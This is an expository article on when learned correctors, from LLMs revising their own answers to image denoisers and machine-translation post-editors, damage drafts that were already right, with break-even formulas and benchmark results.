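# When learned correctors degrade outputs that were already good

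## What a corrector does, and when it does more harm than good

A learned corrector is a model that revises a draft written by another model, the generator. It reads the draft, often together with the original question or source text, and rewrites all, some or none of it. The user usually sees only the revision. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes such systems as having three parts: an initial generator, a refiner, and a source of extra information about the draft, such as an error message or a written critique.

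Correctors have different names depending on what they correct. In machine translation, a post-editor repairs a machine's translation. A grammar corrector repairs sentences written by people or programs, and a refiner repairs solutions to problems in mathematics, logic or code. Since about 2023, the corrector has often been the same language model that wrote the draft. In a critique-and-revise loop, the model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, once or repeatedly. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the method, calls these stages initial response generation, feedback and refinement.

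Correctors also introduce errors into outputs that were right. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correct transcripts of English medical dictation without access to the recording. One transcript read "loss of hair", which matched the reference, but the corrector changed it to "loss of hearing". The revision is fluent and medically plausible, so a reader who sees only the revision has no reason to doubt it.

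### Four outcomes and one subtraction

Suppose that one rule, such as agreement with a reference answer or passing a set of tests, sorts both drafts and revisions into good and bad. A good draft can then stay good or become bad, and a bad draft can become good or stay bad. Three numbers describe how often each happens:

- baseline accuracy, p: the share of drafts that are good before correction;
- correction rate, c: the share of bad drafts that the corrector makes good (some authors write recovery rate or error correction rate);
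- damage rate, d: the share of good drafts that the corrector makes bad (also corruption rate, harm rate or error introduction rate).

Damage is a narrower term than over-correction, which means any change to something that needed none. A post-editor that replaces one acceptable synonym with another has over-corrected but done no damage.

After correction, the good outputs are the good drafts that survived plus the bad drafts that the corrector repaired. Their share is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c. Subtracting the starting share p leaves the change in accuracy:

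change = (1 − p)c − pd

The do-nothing baseline for this comparison is p, the score a system would get by returning every draft unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula for language models that revise their own answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that the formula is an accounting identity and requires no assumptions about how the corrector works. It holds exactly for any set of drafts scored by the same rule before and after correction.

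Correction helps when the change is positive, that is, when (1 − p)c is larger than pd. Multiplying out gives c > p(c + d), so correction helps only while

p < c / (c + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If the rates stay constant from round to round, repeated correction also drives a system's accuracy towards this point, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows.

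For example, a corrector that repairs 35% of bad drafts (c = 0.35) and spoils 5% of good ones (d = 0.05) has a break-even point of 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. The table shows its effect on 1,000 drafts from three generators of different quality. Some counts are fractional because they are averages over many such batches.

| | p = 0.60 | p = 0.875 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 600 | 875 | 950 |
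| Bad drafts | 400 | 125 | 50 |
| Bad drafts fixed | 140 | 43.75 | 17.5 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 30 | 43.75 | 47.5 |
| Net change | +110 | 0 | −30 |
| Accuracy after correction | 71% | 87.5% | 92% |

An unchanged corrector can become harmful when the generator improves. The corrector is the same in every column, and a team that adds it to the weakest generator gains eleven percentage points. If the team later switches to the strongest generator and keeps the corrector, it loses three points and still pays for an extra model call each time.

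The reason is that as p rises, there are fewer bad drafts to fix and more good ones to spoil, just as screening for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms because few people have it. At p = 0.60, about 18% of the changes that alter a draft's status are damage. At p = 0.95, the figure is 73%. According to Reitich, a corrector does more good than harm only if c exceeds d multiplied by p/(1 − p). That multiplier is 3 when three drafts in four are good and 19 when nineteen in twenty are. At p = 0.95, the corrector in the table, with its damage rate of 5%, would therefore have to repair more than 95% of bad drafts to do more good than harm. If it spoiled more than one good draft in nineteen, it would do more harm than good even if it repaired every bad draft.

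### The same arithmetic in measured cases

Rates very close to these occur in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had open-weight language models reconsider their own answers and counted all four outcomes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly (89.3%). It then fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35.0%) and changed 159 of its right answers to wrong ones (5.4%). At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about 86.5%. The model started above that, so revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

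Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model in the same family, had the same correction rate of 35.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but a far worse damage rate of 19.1%. It still gained 25.5 points because its initial accuracy was only 17.4%. Zhang's scoring counts an answer as wrong when the software cannot extract it, so part of that gain may come from more readable answers rather than better arithmetic. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) shows that a revision can be counted as a repair merely because the software could extract the second answer but not the first.

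Even a corrector with a low damage rate can reduce accuracy if the baseline is high enough. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results, GPT-4 Turbo spoiled 3.2% of its right answers and Llama3-8B spoiled 8.3%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama3-8B's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo had few wrong answers to fix, and it fixed only 23.9% of them, compared with 44.9% for Llama3-8B.

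That last difference matters when the break-even point is used as a forecast. The 1,000-draft example holds c and d constant while the generator improves, but real rates may change. A better generator presumably eliminates its easy mistakes first, and the ones that remain may be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a similar pattern among three models revising their own answers: the most accurate, a DeepSeek model at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three models and the most accurate one made few errors to count. But if the pattern is general, the break-even point falls as drafts improve, and a corrector becomes harmful sooner than constant rates would predict. The damage rate could also rise or fall. Both rates therefore need to be measured again for each new generator.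 Reitich accordingly treats them as measurements of a whole set-up (the corrector, its instructions, the tasks and the scoring rule), not as fixed properties of a model.

### The mismatch between training and use

Much of the damage begins because the drafts a corrector is trained on differ from the drafts it later receives. A natural training example pairs a flawed draft with a corrected version, since such a pair contains a repair to learn. If every example is like that, the flawed share (the proportion of drafts that are flawed) is 100% in training. In use it is 1 − p, which is 40% for the weakest generator in the table and 5% for the strongest. Such a corrector has seen no examples of a good draft left unchanged, and its training never penalised it for altering one.

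Tests built from the same kind of data cannot reveal the problem. When every draft in the test is flawed, p is zero and the change in accuracy reduces to c, which cannot be negative, so any corrector will look helpful or, at worst, useless.

A general-purpose language model can end up in the same position without special training, because the instruction can supply the assumption that the answer contains an error. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used a prompt from earlier work that told the model to review its previous answer and "find problems" with it. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked what a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75. Told to find problems, it said it had made a mistake, recalculated the correct daily cost of $2.50, then multiplied that by 15 instead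 of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the prompt's wording matters, using Llama3-8B on three benchmarks. When they just asked the question again, the model fixed an average of 29.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of its right ones. A prompt that encouraged criticism raised these rates to 48.7% and 32.2%, while one that encouraged confidence lowered them to 14.6% and 3.8%. On these averages, the critical prompt lowers the break-even point from about 76% to about 60%, so the corrector fixes more wrong answers but can be used safely with fewer generators. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some trained models corrected themselves often and still finished with lower accuracy than more selective ones.

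### Needless edits, missed errors and wrong repairs

A corrector can go wrong by editing when no edit is needed, by failing to detect an error, or by detecting an error and repairing it wrongly. The medical transcripts of Kudryavtsev and colleagues contain an example of each. The corrector needlessly changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". It left "see you soon" unchanged where the speech recogniser had misheard "seizure", though its instructions forbade adding or deleting words, so it may have had no permitted way to fix the phrase. It detected the error when the recogniser garbled the antifungal oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", but changed the word to "oxycontin", an opioid.

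Chen and colleagues connect these faults to the two rates by splitting each rate into two factors. They study systems that revise an answer only when the model's confidence in it is low. The correction rate is the share of bad drafts that trigger a revision, times the share of those revisions that succeed. The damage rate is the share of good drafts that trigger a revision, times the share of those drafts that the revision spoils. A correction rate of 35% could therefore come from a corrector that detects half of all errors and repairs 70% of those, or from one that detects nearly all errors and repairs just over a third of them, and the two need different remedies. How often revision spoils a good draft depends on the task. Almost any change to a correct number makes it wrong, while a good translation can be reworded a good deal and still be good.

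The evidence is mixed on whether detecting errors or repairing them is the weaker step. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five models of the time could find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions, or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time. Correction worked well once the researchers supplied the mistake's true location, so they concluded that detection was the bottleneck. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, however, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected only 26.8%, which looks like a failure of repair. Claude detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model that fixes more errors than it reports finding cannot simply be detecting each error and then repairing it. It is probably solving the problem again and sometimes reaching a better answer. If so, it could also replace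 a good draft with a worse one.

The faults also differ in how they affect accuracy. A missed error leaves a bad draft bad. So does a wrong repair if drafts are scored only as good or bad, even when the repair adds an opioid to a patient's notes. Both faults lower c and limit what the corrector can gain, but neither can bring accuracy below the do-nothing baseline. Only edits to good drafts can do that. Avoiding those edits requires knowing whether a draft needs revision, and often one doesn't know, as Welleck and colleagues note about mathematical solutions. Even a verifier, a model trained to estimate whether a draft is correct, can wrongly flag enough good drafts to cause needless revisions.

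## Noise removal: what training only on damaged inputs does to clean ones

Denoisers are correctors that engineers built long before language models existed. A denoiser takes a measurement or photograph corrupted by random noise and estimates the original, so the noisy input corresponds to the draft. The simplest form of the problem has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much a denoiser harms an input that had no noise.

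### A denoiser with a single setting

Suppose a signal x varies around an average of zero with a variance of 4, so its typical size is about 2. A sensor adds independent noise n with a variance of 1 and records y = x + n. The denoiser multiplies every reading by the same factor a. Its error is ay − x, which equals (a − 1)x + an. Since signal and noise are independent, the mean squared error on noisy readings is

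4(1 − a)² + a²

The term 4(1 − a)² is the cost of shrinking the signal, and a² is the noise that gets through. A smaller factor removes more of both. Setting the derivative, 2a − 8(1 − a), to zero gives the best compromise:

a = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The denoiser therefore moves every reading a fifth of the way towards the average. This is the Wiener filter, the classical solution to denoising, applied to a single number. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) describes the filter's main limitation as over-smoothing, the loss of fine detail and texture.

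Shrinking reduces the mean squared error on noisy readings from 1 to 0.8. Clean readings have no noise to remove, so shrinking only adds error. A clean reading of 5, for instance, becomes 4, and the mean squared error on clean readings rises from 0 to 4 × 0.2² = 0.16.

Running the denoiser on every input reduces the error by 0.2 on each noisy input and increases it by 0.16 on each clean one. If a share q of the inputs is noisy, the denoiser helps overall only when 0.2q is larger than 0.16(1 − q), so q must exceed 0.16/0.36, or about 44%. Milder noise raises this threshold. For any pair of variances, the error added per clean input is a times the error removed per noisy input, so the break-even share is a/(1 + a). As the noise gets weaker, a approaches 1 and the break-even share approaches one half, because the benefit shrinks slightly faster than the damage.

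An obvious remedy is to train the denoiser on the same mixture of clean and noisy inputs that it will receive in use. If only 10% of inputs are noisy, the average error becomes 4(1 − a)² + 0.1a², and the best factor is 4/4.1, or about 0.976. The table compares this retrained denoiser with the original, with doing nothing, and with a perfect gate that sends only the noisy inputs to the original.

| | Error on noisy inputs | Error on clean inputs | Average error, 10% noisy |
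|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Trained on noisy inputs only (a = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.224 |
| Trained on the mixture (a ≈ 0.976) | 0.954 | 0.0024 | 0.0976 |
| Perfect gate, then a = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |

The original denoiser more than doubles the error of doing nothing. Retraining removes nearly all of the damage to clean inputs, but it also cuts the error reduction on a noisy input by about three-quarters, from 0.2 to 0.046. The retrained denoiser changes its inputs very little and scores only 2.4% better than doing nothing, compared with 20% better for the perfect gate.

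The retrained denoiser makes only small corrections because it has to treat every input alike. If separate evidence gave each reading its own probability π of being noisy, the best factor for that reading would be 4/(4 + π), which shrinks readings more when they are more likely to be noisy. A single reading's value provides little such evidence. A reading of 4, twice the signal's typical size, is only about 1.3 times as likely to come from a noisy input as from a clean one. A photograph provides far more evidence, because noise changes abruptly from pixel to pixel while most photographed subjects do not. How much clean training examples help therefore depends on how well the model can tell clean inputs from noisy ones.

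A denoiser can also partly correct a doubtful value by shrinking it slightly. A text corrector usually has to either make an edit, such as inserting a comma, or leave the text unchanged, so it needs a rule for how likely an error must be to justify an edit.

### How much evidence of a flaw is enough

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a draft is flawed after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is in a flawed draft than in a good one. Suppose an odd phrase is four times as likely to occur in a flawed draft. If half of all drafts are flawed, the phrase raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, an 80% chance of a flaw. If one draft in twenty is flawed, it raises them from 1:19 to 4:19, a 17% chance. A corrector that learned from an even mixture and edits whenever the phrase appears would be right four times in five on its training data. If a better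 generator later reduced flawed drafts to one in twenty, more than four in five of those edits would be needless.

In the extreme case, a corrector trains on no good drafts. Its prior odds that a draft is flawed are then infinite, so no evidence can lower them. It also has no way to learn which features mark a good draft.

When the training set contains both kinds, a simple calculation can adapt a classifier to new proportions without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its share in training, then rescale the results to sum to one. In the example above, the classifier trained on an even mixture gives 0.8 for "flawed" and 0.2 for "good". With new shares of 5% and 95%, the multipliers are 0.1 and 1.9, which give 0.08 and 0.38. After rescaling,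 the probability of "flawed" is 0.08/0.46, which is again 17%.

The share of each class in the new data is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the training shares, adjust every prediction to match, average the adjusted predictions to get a new estimate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 examples of each of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test set, the network's accuracy was 90.1% without adjustment, 93.6% with the estimated shares and 94.0% with the true ones. The method estimated the rare class's share at 14.7%, so a corrector that relied on it would still have edited somewhat too readily. A companion statistical test, which also needs no labels, detected the change in all ten runs at every altered proportion and raised no false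 alarms in the ten runs where the proportion stayed at 50%.

This method has three limitations for correctors. It divides by each class's share of the training data, so it cannot be used on a model that saw no good drafts. It also needs a probability to adjust, and many correctors output only a revision. Finally, it assumes that the proportions of the classes have changed but the drafts within each class look the same as before. This is doubtful when a generator improves, because the remaining errors may be subtler and look more like good drafts.

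The other half of the rule concerns costs. According to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the right decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. For a corrector, this means editing when the probability of a flaw exceeds

cost of a needless edit / (cost of a needless edit + cost of a missed error)

If a needless edit and a missed error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a needless edit is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Elkan also proved that this preference can be built into training by changing the proportion of negative examples, which here are the good drafts. Tripling the number of good drafts moves the threshold from 50% to 75%.

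The denoiser's 44% comes from the same formula, with 0.16 as the harm from a needless correction and 0.2 as the harm from a missed one. The formula assumes that editing a flawed draft fixes it. If repairs succeed only half the time while needless edits always do damage, then with equal harms the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. A corrector that is bad at repairing should therefore edit only on stronger evidence of a flaw.

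### Image denoisers that assume too much noise

Researchers usually score image denoisers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels (dB) how close an image is to the original. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each extra 10 dB means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. They state the noise level as a standard deviation on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness.

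FFDNet (Zhang, Zuo and Zhang, 2017) is a neural network that takes both an image and its noise level as inputs, so a user can deliberately set the level wrong. It was trained on levels from 0 to 75, so its mistakes under a wrong setting come from false information about the image, much as a prompt to "find problems" can mislead a language model about a correct answer. When the level was set too high, FFDNet smoothed away structure along with the noise and sometimes erased faint lines. Some trained versions also produced visible artefacts when the level was set to 60 but was really 25. The researchers suppressed these artefacts by changing how they initialised the network's filters.

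Zhang and colleagues then fixed the noise setting and varied the real noise from 0 to 50. When the real noise was below the setting, the output's PSNR stayed roughly flat, so cleaner inputs did not produce better outputs. This allows a rough estimate of where denoising becomes harmful. With both the setting and the real noise at 25, FFDNet's output averaged 29.19 dB on a standard set of 68 photographs, the same as an untreated image with a noise level of about 9. If the output stays near 29 dB as the real noise falls, denoising moves any image with noise below about 9 further from the original. With the setting at 50, the threshold is about 12. BM3D, a hand-designed denoiser, showed the same flat curve, so the harm comes from the wrong assumption about noise and not from machine learning as such.

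Noise can also vary within one image. In one test, the researchers added strong noise to some regions and weak noise to others. FFDNet raised the image from 20.55 dB to 30.08 dB when given an accurate map of the noise. It reached only 27.45 dB when given the average noise level for every region, because it left noise in the strongly noisy regions and blurred the rest.

Zhang and colleagues still advise users who don't know the noise level to guess high, because the results generally look better than with a low guess. Viewers easily notice leftover noise, but without the original they can't tell that a faint line is missing. Judging a corrector by how its output looks therefore favours over-correction.

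Denoising networks can also fail when noise is stronger than it was in training. Mohan and colleagues trained several types of network on limited ranges of noise and tested them on stronger noise. A network trained on levels from 0 to 10 performed poorly at level 90 because it removed far too little noise. The researchers traced the failure to the constants that such networks add at each layer. Together, these constants produce an offset that is small within the training range but grows extremely fast beyond it. Networks without the constants worked well far outside their training range.

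Removing the constants does not by itself prevent damage to clean inputs. It guarantees that doubling the input doubles the output, but the one-factor denoiser has that property too, and it still turns a clean 5 into a 4. Training on nearly clean images seems to matter more. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) trained a single small network of this kind on noise from level zero to about 64, without giving it the level. It improved images with noise of level 5 by about 6.7 dB and those with noise of level 65 by more than 15 dB. The network evidently adjusted how much noise it removed to suit each image, which the one-factor denoiser cannot do. Markou did not compare training with and without nearly clean images, so the result doesn't show how much they contributed.

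A denoiser trained on a range of noise levels can still degrade nearly clean images if it had few training images. *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (2025) compares two denoisers of the same design, one trained on 100 images and the other on 100,000. On an image neither had seen, the first denoiser's output quality stayed at about 27 dB however little noise the input contained, while the second did much better. The two performed similarly on an image from the training data, so testing only on training images would have missed the problem.

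### Restoration models given images that need no repair

Newer restoration tools remove rain, haze, blur and compression marks as well as noise. In *OPERA*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a collection of these tools on 100 undamaged, high-quality images. A tool that left the images unchanged would have scored an infinite PSNR. The standard tools averaged 40.80 dB, equivalent to an error of roughly 2.3 brightness steps per pixel. The researchers also retrained the tools to work in sequences that maximize the quality of the final image, and the retrained versions averaged 48.11 dB, or about one step per pixel.

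The retraining was not aimed at clean images, but it probably helped because a tool in a sequence often receives a picture that never had the fault it was built to remove, or one that an earlier tool has already fixed. As with the one-factor denoiser, the added restraint also weakened repair, though by much less. On images that did have the relevant fault, PSNR fell only from 28.62 to 28.50 dB, but a learned measure of visible difference, for which lower is better, rose from 0.282 to 0.317.

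The same study provides weak evidence that unnecessary tools help. Zhu and colleagues tried all 340 possible sequences of up to four tools on each of 120 degraded images, and 60% of the best sequences included a tool for a fault that the image didn't have. But for an image with two faults, only 30 of the 340 sequences use matching tools alone, so the best of the other 310 will often beat the best of those 30 by luck. The result also concerns degraded images, where a denoiser may usefully clean up after another tool.

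A restoration model can avoid the trade-off if someone tells it when to leave an image unchanged. *CURE* (Kim and Cho, 2026) adds an explicit "leave unchanged" instruction to OneRestore, a model that takes a text instruction naming the fault to remove. Training penalises any difference between input and output when that instruction is given. With the instruction, the retrained model reproduced its input at 57.05 dB. The original OneRestore managed 23.78 dB with its closest equivalent, the prompt "clear", though it had not been trained to copy a degraded picture on that prompt. Restoration quality rose from 27.74 to 27.85 dB with the new penalty alone, and to 28.28 dB with three further changes to the training. The instruction separates the two tasks, so learning to copy need not make the model repair less, but someone still has to decide which instruction to give.

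Older denoisers mostly blur images, but newer models can also invent detail. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports, from a small set of examples, that a general-purpose image model used for restoration produced clean, sharp and natural pictures that were not faithful reconstructions. Much of their quality came from what the model had learned about how pictures usually look. Invented detail is harder for viewers to notice than blur, which shows them that detail is missing.

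Such changes matter most when another program acts on the result. Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, degraded 200 photographs with noise, motion blur, rain or defocus at three strengths each, restored them, and passed the degraded and restored versions to an object detector. In 18.1% of cases, the restored version led to worse detections. In one case, the detector correctly found a cow in the rainy picture but reported a horse, with more confidence, in the restored one. Every input was degraded, but many were evidently still good enough for the detector.

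By the measure used to train the detector, restoration did harm in 7.8% of motion-blur cases and 32.5% of rain cases. Its average benefit was more than five times as large for motion blur as for rain. Restoring every image still gave the best overall detection score. Pham therefore built an acceptance rule that uses the original and restored images to predict whether restoration will help. On the three kinds of damage the rule had not been trained on, it cut the share of worsened detections from 18.3% to 11.6% and kept 98.8% of the overall score. On 198 photographs of real rain, it accepted only eight restorations but obtained 78% of the improvement from restoring all 198.

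*Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested restoration in a system for recognising people in long-distance video. Restoring every video lowered the mean of three recognition measures by 0.07 percentage points. Adding a gate, which left about 70% of the already clean videos unrestored, turned this into a gain of 0.57 points. Both effects were small, and even with the gate, one of the three measures was slightly worse than with no restoration. The gate also saved some computation.

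The measured size of such effects depends on the mix of test images, just as the denoiser's average error did. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of industrial inspection, measures two harms separately. Restoration can erase the evidence of a real defect, or it can make a detector respond where there is no defect. Only images with defects can lose such evidence, so including clean images in the calculation would lower the rate without any change in the model. The study therefore reports results for defective and clean images separately, and gives a formula that reweights the rate of false responses to the mix of images a factory expects.

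## Machine translation, 2015 to 2019: correctors stopped paying as first drafts improved

In much commercial translation, software writes a draft and a professional corrects it, which is called post-editing. The source sentence, the machine's draft and the human post-edit together form a triplet. In automatic post-editing, a corrector trained on thousands of triplets revises new drafts, given only the source and the draft. *A review of the state-of-the-art in automatic post-editing* (do Carmo, Shterionov and colleagues, 2020) lists uses such as fixing the recurring errors of a translation system that the user cannot retrain, or adapting general-purpose translations to a client's vocabulary and style.

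The main score is the translation edit rate (TER), the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts of position needed to turn an output into the human post-edit, divided by the number of words. A TER of 20 means about 20 edits per 100 words, so lower is better. The do-nothing baseline is the TER of the unchanged drafts.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began a competition in automatic post-editing in 2015. The official baseline was to leave the machine translations unedited, and none of the seven systems beat it that year. All of them over-corrected, though the systems that made the fewest edits improved a larger share of the sentences they changed. The organisers suspected the data was at fault, because it was made up of news sentences that crowd workers had post-edited inconsistently. In 2016 they switched to professional post-edits of texts about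 information technology. The best system cut TER by 3.24 points that year and by 4.88 in 2017.

Translators leave good drafts alone, so real triplets include identity pairs, and these correctors did see some good drafts in training. But real triplets are scarce, so teams added artificial ones. By 2018 they had about 19 million artificial triplets and fewer than 42,000 real ones. The "post-edit" in an artificial triplet is an ordinary human-written sentence, not a correction of the draft. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, attribute over-correction mainly to this imbalance, even though teams usually finish training on real triplets. Scores from the 2018 competition suggest how much the two kinds of triplet can differ. One set of drafts was 16.84 edits per 100 words away from its post-edits, but 42.24 away from independent translations of the same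 sentences. A corrector trained mostly on drafts paired with independent translations learns to rewrite far more than a translator would.

### Two kinds of draft in 2018

In 2018 the organisers supplied English–German drafts from two kinds of translation system. Phrase-based systems, the older kind, assemble a sentence from short phrases using statistics about how people have translated them. Neural systems generate the sentence with a neural network and usually make fewer errors. Five teams entered correctors, all neural. The table gives the results from *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018). "Better" means that a sentence's TER fell, and "worse" means that it rose.

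| | Phrase-based drafts | Neural drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Real training triplets | 28,000 | 13,442 |
| Test drafts | 2,000 | 1,023 |
| Test drafts that needed no edits | 15.0% | 25.2% |
| TER of the drafts | 24.24 | 16.84 |
| TER after the best corrector | 18.00 | 16.46 |
| Drafts the best corrector changed | 82% | 27% |
| Of those: better / worse | 68% / 20% | 47% / 28% |
| Average over all runs: better / worse | 55% / 28% | 34% / 48% |

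The best corrector lowered TER by 6.24 points on the phrase-based drafts but by only 0.38 on the neural ones. On neural drafts, the average run made 48% of the sentences it changed worse. Without three runs from a single team, at 75% to 76%, that average is about 36%, which is still higher than the phrase-based figure. That team had trained one corrector on both kinds of draft, with each draft marked by type, so the corrector may have applied edits learned from the worse drafts to the better ones. But it also did poorly on phrase-based drafts, so the shared training can't be the whole explanation.

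The best corrector for phrase-based drafts improved 1,111 of the 1,700 flawed ones (65%), while the best for neural drafts improved 131 of 766 (17%). Correctors also damaged fewer drafts, with the share of all drafts made worse falling from 17% to 8%, but repairs fell much further. This fits the suspicion, raised earlier about language models that revise their own answers, that a better generator leaves errors that are harder to repair. The organisers suggest this happens because neural systems make far fewer word-order errors, so the remaining errors are mostly in word choice, where correctors are less reliable.

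One of the teams, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz, wrote that the results might mean the end of neural post-editing "for strong neural in-domain systems" (quoted in do Carmo et al.). In-domain systems are adapted to the subject matter they translate, as the 2018 systems were.

### Draft quality against the type of system

The 2018 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of draft quality, because the neural task had better drafts but also less than half as many real training triplets. The organisers nevertheless concluded that the quality of the drafts matters more than the type of system that wrote them. Their main evidence was a 2017 German–English task whose drafts were phrase-based but very good, with a TER of 15.55 and 45% needing no edits. The best corrector gained only 0.26 points, similar to the gain on the neural drafts a year later.

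*Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a new English–Russian task in which 61.4% of the neural drafts were already perfect and no run improved on the unedited drafts. The 2020 round used Wikipedia articles and neural systems that had not been adapted to the subject matter, so the drafts were much worse, and post-editing again produced large gains (Chatterjee, Freitag and colleagues, 2020, *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*).

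| Year and languages | Type of draft | Drafts needing no edits | TER of drafts | Change from best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 English–Spanish | phrase-based | – | 23.84 | +0.31 |
| 2016 English–German | phrase-based | – | 24.76 | −3.24 |
| 2017 English–German | phrase-based | 14% | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2017 German–English | phrase-based | 45% | 15.55 | −0.26 |
| 2018 English–German | phrase-based | 15% | 24.24 | −6.24 |
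| 2018 English–German | neural | 25% | 16.84 | −0.38 |
| 2019 English–German | neural | 25% | 16.84 | −0.78 |
| 2019 English–Russian | neural | 61% | 16.16 | +0.43 |
| 2020 English–German | neural | 7% | 31.56 | −11.35 |
| 2020 English–Chinese | neural | under 1% | 59.49 | −12.13 |

The 2020 results rule out several other explanations. The 2020 drafts were neural, so correctors can improve neural output. Each 2020 task had only 7,000 real training triplets, about half as many as the 2018 neural task, so a shortage of triplets can't by itself explain the small gain in 2018. The organisers once thought that correctors did well on repetitive texts because the same repairs could be reused. But the 2020 texts were the least repetitive in the competition's history, and the Russian texts were the most repetitive.

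The German and Russian drafts of 2019 had almost the same TER, yet the best corrector improved the German drafts and degraded the Russian ones, so average quality doesn't explain everything. The two sets differed in how the errors were spread. The Russian texts were mostly short strings from Microsoft Office, such as menu commands. Of these drafts, 61.4% were perfect and only about 2% more had a TER of 10 or less, so nearly all the imperfect ones needed substantial changes. The right policy was to leave most drafts alone and rework the rest heavily, and the correctors did neither well. The best run changed 92 of 1,023 drafts, improving 17 and worsening 49. The organisers add that Russian words take many different forms, so a training set of a given size contains fewer examples of each.

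The 2015 round is a second exception. Its drafts were about as poor as those of 2016 and 2017, so there was plenty to repair, but every corrector failed. Correctors can evidently fail even on poor drafts if the post-edits are inconsistent.

### Harmless rewording and real damage

All these scores compare a revision with one human post-edit. A sentence usually has many good translations, so a corrector can lose points for a rewording that does no harm. Chatterjee (2019), in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis, gives an example of over-correction that also exposes this weakness:

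- Source: "All values, even primitive values, are objects."
- Draft: "alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte."
- Revision: "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte."
- Reference: "Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte."

The draft is ungrammatical, although Chatterjee considers it almost correct and says the corrector should have left it alone. The German construction "handelt es sich um" needs the preposition "bei" before the values, as in the reference. The revision uses the plain verb "sind" ("are") and reads correctly, but its TER, an error score, is twice as high. If punctuation marks count as words, the draft is four edits away from the 13-word reference, a TER of 31, and the revision is eight edits away, a TER of 62.

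The competition's organisers classify edits by whether the original passage was faulty or sound and whether the edit was right or wrong. TER penalises every edit to a sound passage, though only the wrong ones make the translation worse. The 48% of changed sentences that "got worse" in 2018 therefore include an unknown number of harmless rewordings.

The organisers estimated that number by rescoring every output against two references, the post-edit and an independent translation. A harmless rewording is more likely to match one of two references than the post-edit alone. On phrase-based drafts, adding the second reference lowered the TER of the untouched drafts by 0.48 points and that of the best corrector by 0.97, which suggests that many of the corrector's penalised edits were acceptable. Neural drafts did not show this pattern, and in 2019 the second reference improved the scores of the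 untouched German drafts slightly more than those of the average corrector. But the method can easily miss harmless edits, because one extra translation covers only a few of the possible wordings.

Human ratings are better evidence. In 2018, 12 German speakers rated how much of each source sentence's meaning the output expressed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Phrase-based drafts averaged 75.9, the best corrector 93.3 and human post-edits 95.9. For neural drafts, none of the five correctors was significantly better or worse than leaving the drafts unchanged. One of the five came from the team whose runs had the highest share of worsened sentences. By TER, that team's main run made 342 of the 1,023 sentences worse and 50 better, but its average rating was 89.5, against 90.2 for the unchanged drafts. The difference comes to about two points for each of the 342 sentences, so most of those edits probably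 preserved the meaning. But the raters judged only meaning, so they wouldn't have penalised a wrong product term or a clumsy phrase that preserved it.

The 2019 ratings support the same conclusion. The best German corrector reduced the drafts' TER by less than 5%, but raters scored its output 88.9, halfway between the untouched drafts (87.4) and the human post-edits (90.4). The differences were small, though, and in pairwise comparisons this corrector beat only four of the seven other automatic outputs (six correctors' revisions and the untouched drafts).

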